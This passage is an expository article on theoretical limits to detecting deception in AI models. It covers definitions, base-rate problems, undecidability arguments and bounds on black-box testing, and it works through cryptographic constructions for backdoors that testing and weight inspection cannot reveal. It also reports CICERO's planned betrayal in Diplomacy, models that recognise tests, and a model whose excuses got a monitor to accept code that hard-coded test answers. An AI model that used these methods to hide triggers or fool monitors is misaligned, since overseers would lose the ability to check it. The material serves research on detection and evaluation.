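# Theoretical limits on detecting deception in highly capable models

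## What a limit on detecting deception is

Deception detection, in AI research, is the attempt to find out whether a model is leading people to believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. Developers want it because much of their evidence about a model's safety comes from watching how it behaves, and that evidence would be worthless if the model behaved well only while being watched. Researchers have built several kinds of detector, which catch some cases and miss others. A theoretical limit is an argument that some deception would get past every detector of a certain type, including those nobody has built yet.

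Arguments of this sort come from cryptography, statistics and attempts to work out what it means for a machine to believe something. The meanings of "deception" and "undetectable" vary between these arguments, so anyone comparing them has to define the terms first.

### Deception, error and role-play

Deception means systematically causing a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed much the same definition, worded to leave open whether an AI system literally has beliefs or goals. One of its examples is CICERO, a system that Meta trained to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England its help if anyone invaded the North Sea, then told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Because CICERO made the plan with Germany before the promise to England,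 a change of mind halfway through can't explain the betrayal.

A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also defines deception by its effects: someone receives a signal, forms a false belief and acts on it, and the AI system benefits. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want detectors for a narrower category, *strategic* deception, where the system attempts to cause the false belief. Their reason is that developers can measure flattery, for example, from a model's behaviour and then train the model to do it less, whereas a model that deceives strategically might work against the measurement.

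Many false statements fit neither definition. A model that gets last month's election wrong because its training data ended a year ago has made an error and is not using the falsehood to bring about some outcome. The same is true when a model hallucinates, fluently inventing facts or citations.

Role-play is more awkward. Smith and colleagues discuss a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, with the President asking whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all was secure, which was false in the story, but it wrapped the reply in stage directions about posture and tone of voice. An actor who speaks a false line on stage is not lying to the audience, and the model may likewise have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. (Whether it was depends on what the model "believed" about the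 scene, which is hard to establish.)

### What people ask of a detector

A detector is any procedure that takes a model, an input or an output and returns a verdict on whether deception is present. It can be a person reading transcripts, a second AI model, or a statistical test on the first model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Much of the theory concerns backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The model judges ordinary applications well, but it approves any application that contains a secret pattern, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm sells this pattern to customers. The pattern is a trigger, which is an input, or a feature of inputs, that makes a model switch to its hidden behaviour.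 A backdoor is the mechanism that responds to the trigger and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour normal.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, applies this vocabulary to deception. A model might perform well throughout training because it has worked out what its trainers reward, then behave differently when it sees clues that training is over. Those clues act as a trigger. ARC points out that the analogy is imperfect, because an attacker plants a backdoor on purpose, while this behaviour would have to arise from ordinary training.

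With these terms it is possible to separate three questions that often travel under the one name of "detecting deception":

- The model question: does this model contain hidden deceptive behaviour at all? ARC's term for answering it is static detection, since no particular input comes into it.
- The trigger question: is the input now in front of the model a trigger? This is runtime detection.
- The output question: is this particular statement deceptive? The deception team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, defines lie detection this way in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026): given a statement, classify whether it is a lie for the model concerned.

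A limit on one of these need not be a limit on the others. Even if the bank cannot tell whether its model contains a backdoor, it can make several copies of each application as it arrives, with small random changes, and compare the model's verdicts on the copies with its verdict on the original. If a pattern in the last digits triggered the original verdict, the random changes will probably destroy that pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues, who prove that their backdoors are hidden, also analyse a defence of this kind. It requires a smoothness assumption and random changes larger than the alteration the trigger makes. Under those conditions, the defence protects the bank even if the bank never learns whether the model has a backdoor.

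Conversely, even a perfect runtime detector would not make it easy to tell whether a model has a backdoor, because someone would first have to find a trigger to test. A loan officer who happens to know an applicant's real income can also catch a false output without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

### Access and probes

How much users can learn from a detector depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also counts the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further, as part of white-box access. Various grey-box arrangements fall between the two, such as seeing some activations but no weights.

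The same paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how developers built and deployed the system. This information can matter as much as the weights. ARC notes that in one of its own impossibility constructions, a defender who had the attacker's secret key would find detection easy. It takes this as a sign that records of how a model was trained might make detection possible where inspecting the finished model fails.

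The most common white-box detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. FAR.AI's team is optimistic about probes. It argues that a model probably has to represent the truth it is concealing to keep up a consistent false story, and that a probe can detect that representation. A linear probe also has no goals that a hostile model could appeal to. The team concedes that such a probe can only detect what the model represents linearly, and that it may learn the wrong feature in training.

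### False alarms and base rates

Every detector with a threshold trades false positives, where it flags something honest, against false negatives, where it misses a deception. Recall is the share of deceptive cases that the detector catches.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, shows how sharply detection can fall when fewer false alarms are allowed. It includes a probe trained to spot falsification in recorded agent sessions. The probe is excellent by the usual summary measure: given one session with falsification and one without, it scores the falsified one higher about 98 times in 100. With the threshold set to allow alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it catches 56.8% of the falsified sessions. With 1% allowed, it catches 18.9%, about a third as many.

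Even a far better detector runs into trouble when deception is rare. Take one with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, and suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million outputs, 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are honest, and it flags 9,999 of those. That makes about 100 false alarms for each true one. In general, writing $D$ for deception and $A$ for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

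$$P(D\mid A)=\frac{P(D)\,P(A\mid D)}{P(D)\,P(A\mid D)+P(\text{not }D)\,P(A\mid \text{not }D)}$$

which here comes to just under 1%. The mistake of reading "99% accurate" as "99% of alarms are real" is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same figures for a medical test and then applied the reasoning to software that watches for computer break-ins. His conclusion carries over directly: the false-positive rate, much more than the recall, determines whether the alarms are worth anything. Raising recall to 100% in the example above adds a single catch per million outputs. To get down to one false alarm per true one, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

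All of this depends on the base rate, and nobody has a good estimate of that rate for strategic deception. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors that must predict unethical actions, assumes a rate of 8%. It takes this figure from the share of malicious queries among users because no better one was available. At 8%, about nine in ten of the 99%-recall detector's alarms would be correct.

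Base rates do not make detection impossible, though. A hundred false alarms per true one is tolerable if someone can check each alarm quickly and correctly. The difficulty is doing this when the model is more capable than the person checking.

### Two senses of "undetectable"

Two urns each hold a million balls. One has 500,000 red and 500,000 blue; the other has 500,001 red and 499,999 blue. Someone picks an urn by a coin toss, draws one ball and asks which urn it came from. The best possible strategy is right 50.00005% of the time. A supercomputer would not help, because the ball does not carry the information needed to do better. The difference between the urns is statistically undetectable from a single draw.

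Suppose two urns hold slips of paper, each with a 600-digit number on it. The numbers in one urn are products of two primes of about 300 digits, and those in the other are products of three primes of about 200 digits. No number appears in both urns, so anyone with unlimited time could factor the number on a slip and name the right urn every time. But nobody knows a fast way to do this, and cryptographers believe the difference is computationally undetectable. Whoever wrote the slip knows the factors and can use them to prove at once which urn it came from. In a backdoored model, a secret key gives its holder the same kind of advantage.

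Replace the slips with trained models, honest ones in one urn and altered ones in the other, and this becomes the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use. A detector $A$ receives a model $Z$ and outputs 1 for "altered". The alteration is computationally undetectable if, for every $A$ that runs in polynomial time,

$$\left|\Pr_{Z\ \text{honest}}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\ \text{altered}}[A(Z)=1]\right|$$

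is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the size parameter grows. Polynomial time is the usual stand-in for "feasible": the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

If $A$ has no limit on its running time, the largest gap it can achieve is the total variation distance between the two distributions. An alteration is statistically undetectable when that distance is close to zero. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that the distance is this small for one class of networks, even when all the weights are visible. A defender with unlimited computing power could still find the secret pattern by exhaustive search, but finding it would be little evidence that anyone had planted it, because honestly trained networks of the same class also contain such patterns.

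Computational undetectability nearly always depends on a cryptographic hardness assumption, which is an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. Some assumptions are generic, such as the claim that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse). Others name a specific problem, such as approximating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional lattice. The theorems are therefore conditional. Their proofs show how to convert any successful detector into a solver for the hard problem, so the detector cannot exist if the problem is hard. Proving these assumptions is a long way off because it would also settle the P versus NP question. Cryptographers rely on them because years of attempts to break them have failed, and because much of the world's encryption would be insecure if they were false.

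### Worst cases and the models people train

Most impossibility theorems are worst-case claims that some model, or some way of producing models, defeats every detector in a given class. They do not imply that a model from an ordinary training run would defeat those detectors, or even be hard to catch. Similarly, airlines can schedule their crews even though no known algorithm quickly solves every scheduling problem.

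It therefore matters who or what supplies the worst case in each theorem. In the backdoor results, a malicious trainer does. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier if the detector has only black-box access. If the detector also sees the weights, the trainer needs a particular kind of network. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, the white-box proof by Goldwasser and colleagues covers simple networks in which training leaves the first layer of weights at its random starting values, whereas training a deep network normally adjusts all the weights. The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues covers deep networks, but it also requires a frozen random first layer.

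ARC points out that an adversary with no constraints always wins, but that any particular constraint a theorist imposes may be unrealistic. One of ARC's constructions hides a trigger using elaborate cryptography that ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce. ARC does not dismiss the construction, because trained networks are already largely unreadable to researchers, and something looser than cryptography might hide a trigger well enough.

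Worst cases are also useful for testing methods, even if no one expects them to occur. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for ways to get a model to report what it knows, and they reject a method as soon as they can describe one coherent scenario in which it fails, however improbable. Such a counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail on real models, which is an empirical question.

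### Five grounds for a limit

The arguments for a limit rest on five grounds. First, tests cover only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they will miss a rare enough trigger. Second, cryptographic hardness can hide a backdoor even from a detector with access to all of the model's weights. Third, a model may represent the world in concepts that don't match human ones. Christiano and colleagues fear that training such a model to answer people's questions may produce the answers a human observer would believe instead of the true ones. Fourth, detectors need verified examples of deception for training and evaluation, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have them. Fifth, the detector may be weaker than the model it monitors. FAR.AI's team built a model whose dubious excuses led a small monitor to accept code that hard-coded the answer to a test, even though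 the team had explicitly instructed the monitor to look for that trick.

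## What testing a model's behaviour can and cannot establish

The broadest argument against detection rests on a theorem about computer programs in general, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property is semantic and non-trivial. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Has fewer than 100 lines of code" is not semantic, because it depends on how the code is written, and it can be checked by counting. "Never prints the letter X" is both semantic and non-trivial, so it is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm can settle it for every program.

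Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They use a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Suppose the judge rejects deceptive outputs. A program never deceives if the judge accepts its output on every input. A program that only prints "hello" has this property and one that regularly prints lies does not, so the property is non-trivial and Rice's theorem applies.

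The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable. Suppose we had a perfect deception checker and wanted to know whether program $A$ stops on input $i$. We could write a program $B$ that runs $A$ on $i$, discards the result, and then runs a known deceiver. $B$ deceives if $A$ stops; otherwise $B$ never outputs anything, so it deceives nobody. Running the checker on $B$ would therefore solve the halting problem for $A$, so the checker cannot exist. Melo and colleagues also describe a more direct counterexample, a model that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the model's own code, and does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

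Deception may depend on more than inputs and outputs, since the same false sentence could be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Rice's theorem would then not strictly cover it, but the halting argument still works, because the second half of $B$ can be any program that everyone agrees is deceptive.

### One model at a time

Haider draws a very strong conclusion from this in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, arguing that nobody could ever fully contain a superintelligent AI. The argument relies partly on a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. As Haider summarises it, the proof supposes that the AI's code includes an operation that harms humans, and shows that predicting whether the AI will ever execute that operation amounts to solving the halting problem.

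But undecidability means only that no single method works for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding the question for a particular function. A developer has one model to check, or a few dozen, and can use a different method on each.

A trained network is also a much simpler object than an arbitrary program. With its weights fixed and the length of its input bounded, it always finishes after a set amount of computation, and it could in principle be written out as a very long table of inputs and outputs. Melo and colleagues point out that if inputs are $L$ bits long, a checker could run the network on all $2^L$ of them and submit every output to the judge. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is infeasible in practice. Language models read text as tokens, which are words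 or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are more possible 16-token prompts than atoms in the observable universe.

Even if a model is guaranteed to finish, an agent built around it may not be. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers cap the length of a language model's reply in case the model never produces the marker that ends it. But an agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, and nothing guarantees that this loop will end. A counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee.

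Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness helps less than it seems to. He accepts that checking one fixed finite system is decidable. For some specifications, however, the check is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The problem also becomes undecidable when one verifier has to cover all finite systems, by a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot. These points are correct, but a developer releasing a particular model does not need a verifier that covers all finite systems.

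Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger for self-modifying systems. He proves that for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next modification will preserve a safety property. But his conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety certified to last is too strong. A counterexample uses the property "gives an answer to every input" and a rule that rewrites a program so that answers of 0 become 1, answers of 1 become 0, and any other answer becomes an endless loop. This rule meets the conditions of his theorem. It turns a program that always answers 0 into one that always answers 1, then back into one that always answers 0, and so on forever. The behaviour never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that every version answers every input.

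Developers can also avoid the problem of arbitrary programs by accepting only programs they can show to have the desired property. Compilers for many programming languages already reject any program they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly. Rice's theorem allows this because the checker doesn't have to accept every good program. Melo and colleagues want AI systems to be built on the same principle, from verified parts combined by operations that preserve the desired property.

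They also propose a filter for any model that is guaranteed to halt: a judge checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with an approved stock reply. They concede that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. For deception, this is nearly the whole problem, since the judge would have to recognise deceptive statements. Training a large language model also does not produce a proof that the model is honest.

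### What an accurate and trusted system must leave unanswered

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a theorem that sounds closer to deception than it is. They consider an AI system that may answer a question or abstain, and define three terms:

- The system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. Abstaining doesn't count against it.
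- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a human can provably solve an instance of a task, the system has some non-zero chance of solving it too.

No system can satisfy all three definitions. The main version of the theorem is about checking whether programs halt, but the paper extends it to whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, and to semantic properties in general.

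The proof for harm uses a checker $A$ that always finishes and does nothing harmful itself, and a program $R$ that runs $A$ on $R$'s own code. If $A$ returns "harmless", $R$ does something harmful; otherwise $R$ does something harmless. An accurate $A$ never returns "harmless" for $R$, because that answer would be wrong, so $R$ always does something harmless. Anyone who trusts $A$ can therefore prove that $R$ is harmless, but $A$ can never return that answer. Retraining $A$ to handle $R$ doesn't help, because someone can write a new $R$ that runs the retrained $A$.

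Relaxing the accuracy requirement doesn't avoid the theorem either. A system could instead state probabilities that need only be right to within 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, one can construct a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system must abstain.

The theorem does not show that a deceptive model would get past the detector, $A$. An accurate $A$ abstains on $R$, which is harmless. A second program could also run $A$ on its own code, but do something harmless if $A$ returns "harmful" and something harmful otherwise. Either verdict would be false, so an accurate $A$ has to abstain again, and the program does something harmful. A developer who refuses to deploy any program on which $A$ abstains would lose the harmless first program but avoid the harmful second one. Accuracy as defined here also differs from honesty, because a system that makes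 an innocent mistake is inaccurate, while one that misleads people using only true statements is accurate.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result covers the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. The worst case requires a program that can run the detector on itself, which they suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", may not be far-fetched for general-purpose systems.

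In a version of the theorem for programs with a time limit of $T$ steps, the checker fails only if it runs for slightly less than $T$ steps itself. A checker with more time can run the program and see what it does.

### How many tests a rare trigger takes

Since nobody can run every input, testers run a sample. Suppose that each test independently has a probability $\varepsilon$ of containing a trigger. The probability that $m$ tests all miss is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To get this down to some small value $\eta$, and so find the trigger with confidence $1-\eta$, a tester needs about

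$$m\approx\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the tester wants 95% confidence, then $\ln 20\approx 3$ and the answer is about 3 million tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 4.6 million.

By the same formula, after $m$ tests without a trigger, a tester can be 95% confident that the trigger rate is below about $3/m$. A million such tests are therefore compatible with a rate of nearly three in a million. If triggers were as common in use as in testing, a service handling a billion requests a day could receive almost 3,000 triggers in that time.

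An automated system can feasibly run three million tests, but $\varepsilon$ could be far smaller. If the trigger is one particular string of ten lowercase letters, each random ten-letter string a tester submits has a 1 in 141 trillion chance of matching it. At a thousand tests a second, the tester would need more than 13,000 years to reach 95% confidence.

These calculations assume that testers notice when they have hit a trigger. They will notice if the hidden behaviour is a crash or a burst of abuse. But they might mistake a plausible false statement for an ordinary answer if they cannot check it, so finding the right input may not be enough to detect the behaviour.

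### Triggers that are rarer in testing than in use

A low trigger rate in testing is more worrying if the rate in use is higher. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies this case. One of its examples is a self-driving car that developers test on data with very little snow and then sell to someone who lives where it snows all the time. A model that can recognise tests could produce the same gap between testing and use, with "this is not a test" as the trigger. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its proofs fail, so each one needs checking.

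Let $\varepsilon$ be the trigger rate in testing and $\delta$ the (much higher) rate in deployment. Every output receives a loss between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs. The tester sees the model's outputs on $m$ random test inputs and has to estimate its average loss in deployment. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

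$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof compares two models, a safe one and an unsafe one, that behave identically except on triggers. Someone tosses a coin to choose one of them and hands it to the tester. The argument then has four steps:

1. The two models' average losses in deployment differ by at least $\delta L$.
2. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test contains a trigger, and the results are the same whichever model the tester has. Any rule for guessing which model it is must therefore be wrong with probability at least $\frac{1}{2}(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
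3. An estimate that falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two losses is off by at least half the gap, $\delta L/2$.
4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the bound on the average error over the two models. The error on the worse of the two cannot be smaller than the average.

These steps are sound. Suppose half of all deployed inputs contain a trigger ($\delta=0.5$), the model does maximal harm on triggers and none elsewhere ($L=1$), and triggers make up one in a million test inputs. After 100,000 tests, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is still about 0.90, and the expected error is at least 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is conservative. When no trigger appears in the tests, the tester cannot tell whether the true value is 0 or 0.5, and an estimate of 0.25 is off by 0.25 either way. Accounting for this doubles the minimum error to about 0.23.

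More testing helps. Srivastava's bound falls to about 0.006 after 3 million tests, so it matters only while the number of tests is small compared with $1/\varepsilon$. The bound also depends on testers having no access to deployment inputs. If they could sample real traffic in which half the inputs contained a trigger, five samples would miss it only 3% of the time. Srivastava adds that his models are worst cases and the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

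### Testers who choose their own inputs

Real testers do not just draw inputs at random. They try something, look at the answer and follow up whatever seems odd. Srivastava's second bound covers these adaptive testers, and its proof has to use a trigger that leaves them nothing to follow up. He scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random hash function, which assigns each input a number between 0 and 1 in a patternless way, and makes an input a trigger if its number is below $\varepsilon$. Every new query then hits a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, however cleverly the tester chose it, so $m$ queries find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. The minimum error comes out as

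$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon),$$

provided that deployed inputs are too varied for the tester to try a large share of them.

Here $\varepsilon$ has replaced $\delta$, and with the same numbers as before, the minimum error falls from 0.11 to about 0.0000002. It falls because the hash scatters triggers evenly, so deployed inputs contain them no more often than test inputs do. Although the tester cannot find the triggers, hardly any user will encounter one.

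Triggers can be common in deployment and still impossible for a tester to find only if whoever supplies the deployed inputs knows something the tester does not. Srivastava creates this difference with the cryptographic assumption that trapdoor one-way functions exist. Only someone who holds a secret called the trapdoor can feasibly reverse such a function. In his construction, each input has two parts, $x$ and $\pi$, and is a trigger if $f(\pi)=x$ for a function $f$ hidden inside the model. Someone with the trapdoor can find a matching $\pi$ for any $x$, so every deployed input can be a trigger. A tester who doesn't know $f$ is supposed to have no feasible way of finding one.

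The proof of this last claim has a gap. A one-way function is hard to reverse on random values, but it may still be easy to reverse on a few well-known ones. RSA, the standard example of a trapdoor function, raises a number to a fixed power and takes the remainder after dividing by a large number. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the input $(1,1)$ is a trigger for every key, and a tester could find it on the first try.

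The gap is easy to close by making the trigger a long random password that appears in every deployed input and in no test. Each query a black-box tester makes then has a negligible chance of containing the password, even if the tester has unlimited computing power, so defeating the tester requires no cryptographic assumption. Cryptography becomes important once the tester can read the weights, where an ordinary password might be visible.

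### Adding a probe

Srivastava's last bound is meant to show that white-box access removes the obstacle. It gives the tester a probe that reports whether an input has activated the hidden behaviour. The quality of the probe is

$$\gamma=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1,$$

where sensitivity is the share of triggers it flags and specificity the share of other inputs it leaves alone. The theorem requires a $\gamma$ above zero. The tester also has to know both rates, in order to correct for the probe's mistakes, and needs samples of deployment inputs. According to the theorem, the tester can then estimate the average loss in deployment to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a failure probability of at most $\eta$, from

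$$m\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

deployment samples and as many evaluation samples. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each. The trigger rate in testing does not appear in the formula.

The proof contains an error. The correction that is supposed to recover the average loss on triggers from the average loss on flagged inputs ignores how many inputs the probe flagged. Suppose that 10% of inputs are triggers, with a loss of 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The same 90% probe flags equal numbers of triggers and false alarms, so the average loss among flagged inputs is 0.5. Srivastava's formula then gives an estimate of 0.56 for the loss on triggers, when the true value is 1. The final estimate of average loss is 0.012 instead of 0.10, and collecting more samples does not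 bring it closer.

A better formula could fix the correction, but the testers would still need the right data. If they can score the model's outputs on deployment inputs, they don't need the probe, because the plain average of 738 scores is within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence. If they can't, they have to use evaluation inputs to learn how much harm triggers do. When only one evaluation input in a million is a trigger, a sample of 62,000 will probably not contain any.

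## Backdoors that inspecting the weights cannot reveal

A long random password hides a trigger from testers who can only query a model. Testers who can read the weights can also look for the password or the part of the network that checks it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that cryptography can make this search fail too, but only for small networks of particular kinds. Two later papers cover larger networks, each by restricting what an honest network looks like.

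### Train, Backdoor and Activate

In the loan example, where a bank outsources training to a dishonest firm, the formal version has three algorithms:

- Train is the honest procedure that the bank ordered. It takes labelled examples, such as past applications with the right decision attached, and returns a classifier $h$ that outputs $1$ for "approve" or $-1$ for "reject".
- Backdoor is the procedure that the firm runs instead. It returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key, which the firm keeps.
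- Activate takes any application $x$ and the key, and returns an altered application $x'$. The two differ by no more than a fixed small amount, but they receive opposite decisions: $\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$.

The backdoor is black-box or white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm with that kind of access can tell Backdoor's classifiers from Train's noticeably better than chance. With either property, the firm must deliver an accurate classifier, because the bank could otherwise notice the difference by testing it on past applications. Triggers must also be vanishingly rare among ordinary applications.

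Under these definitions, "undetectable" means "looks like something Train would have produced", so whether a network is undetectable can depend on which training procedure the bank ordered.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which is meant to protect the firm's business by stopping a customer who has bought one altered application from working out how to alter a friend's. The definition compares two attackers who both have the full classifier, one of whom can also submit applications of their choice to Activate and see the altered versions it returns. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access raises the attacker's chance of producing a new pair of nearby applications with opposite decisions by only a negligible amount. The definition uses a comparison because ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that flip the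 decision even though nobody planted them. An attacker might find one without learning anything about the backdoor.

### A lock that anyone can see and nobody can pick

The simplest construction in the paper uses a checksum. The firm divides the numbers in an application into $n$ groups and computes one bit for each group, which records whether the number of non-negative entries is odd or even. If the $n$ bits match a secret pattern, the backdoor controls the output. An ordinary application matches with probability $2^{-n}$, and the firm can make any application match by flipping the signs of at most $n$ entries. Querying the model will never reveal this backdoor, but anyone who reads the network can find the pattern and use it.

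A digital signature scheme solves the second half of that problem. The signer generates a private key for signing and a public key for checking, and can use the private key to compute a valid signature for any message. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but they cannot feasibly produce one without the private key, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages. Phones use such schemes to check that a software update came from the manufacturer. The phone holds only the public key, so a thief who takes it apart still cannot sign an update.

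To build the backdoor, the firm reads each application as three parts $(w,y,\sigma)$. Most of the application is $w$, a single bit $y$ encodes the decision that the customer wants, and $\sigma$ consists of details small enough to change unnoticed, such as final digits. The backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

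The classifier contains the public key, and the private key is the backdoor key. To get a customer approved, the firm sets $y=0$, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$.

Black-box undetectability follows from the difficulty of forging signatures. The honest and backdoored classifiers give the same answer to every application that lacks a valid signature, so a tester who found an application on which they differ would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, the tester sees only answers that the honest classifier would also have given, and cannot tell which classifier it is. The construction works on top of any classifier, and signature schemes exist if one-way functions do. As Quanta Magazine points out, the guarantee therefore holds as long as any kind of cryptography is possible.

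Non-replicability also follows from the difficulty of forging signatures. Suppose an attacker studies many altered applications and then produces a new one. If it contains a new valid signature, the attacker has forged that signature. If it doesn't, the altered applications were no help, because the attacker could have generated a fresh pair of keys, put the new public key into the classifier and signed as many practice examples as they liked.

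Because of the signature backdoor, the bank could not certify by testing that a classifier is robust, meaning that it has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. The firm could add the backdoor to one of them, and a slight change to almost any application would then reverse the decision. No efficient series of queries would distinguish this classifier from a robust one.

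By the forgery argument, no efficient procedure can find an application on which $\tilde h$ differs from $h$, even given the full description of $\tilde h$. A bank that reads the weights could still detect the backdoor by recognising the signature check, which a loan classifier has no reason to contain. In the crudest version, the check is separate code attached to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network four layers deep can check certain signatures, so the firm could place the check inside a deeper network without adding layers. They do not prove that an inspector would fail to spot it there.

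### Tampering only with the random numbers

To get a backdoor past an inspector who reads the weights, the firm has to deliver a network that looks as if Train had produced it. Goldwasser and colleagues do this by running Train on the unaltered training data and changing only the random numbers it starts from.

Their main example is a method called random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

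$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product of $g_i$ and $x$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The honest algorithm draws every entry of every $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and picks each shift $b_i$ at random between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts only the output weights $w_i$.

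The firm picks a secret vector $s$ and draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is always extremely close to a half-integer, such as $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac32$ or $-\tfrac52$. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". A cloud of such points looks like an ordinary Gaussian cloud from almost any angle, but it consists of thin parallel layers perpendicular to $s$.

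The key is $s$, and Activate adds it to the application. This changes the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly $2\pi$ times a half-integer, which is an odd number of half-turns, so the cosine changes sign. A term that contributed $0.8$ to the sum now contributes about $-0.8$. Because every term changes sign, the sum does too, and the decision flips. The proof assumes that the sum was not so close to zero that the tiny deviations from exact half-integers could matter. The firm also confines the layered pattern to a small random subset of the entries, which limits how many numbers in the application have to change.

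The proof of white-box undetectability shows that any detector able to tell backdoored networks from honest ones could be used to solve the hard problem of deciding whether a batch of vectors was drawn from a Gaussian or a pancake-shaped distribution. Someone given such a batch could use the vectors as the $g_i$, carry out the rest of the training and run the detector on the resulting network. Because the remaining steps are identical in the two cases, the detector's output would reveal which distribution the vectors came from.

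Telling the two kinds of vector apart is a variant of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, or CLWE. In that problem, a solver receives pairs $(y,z)$ in which $y$ is a Gaussian vector. Either every $z$ is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or

$$z=\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1$$

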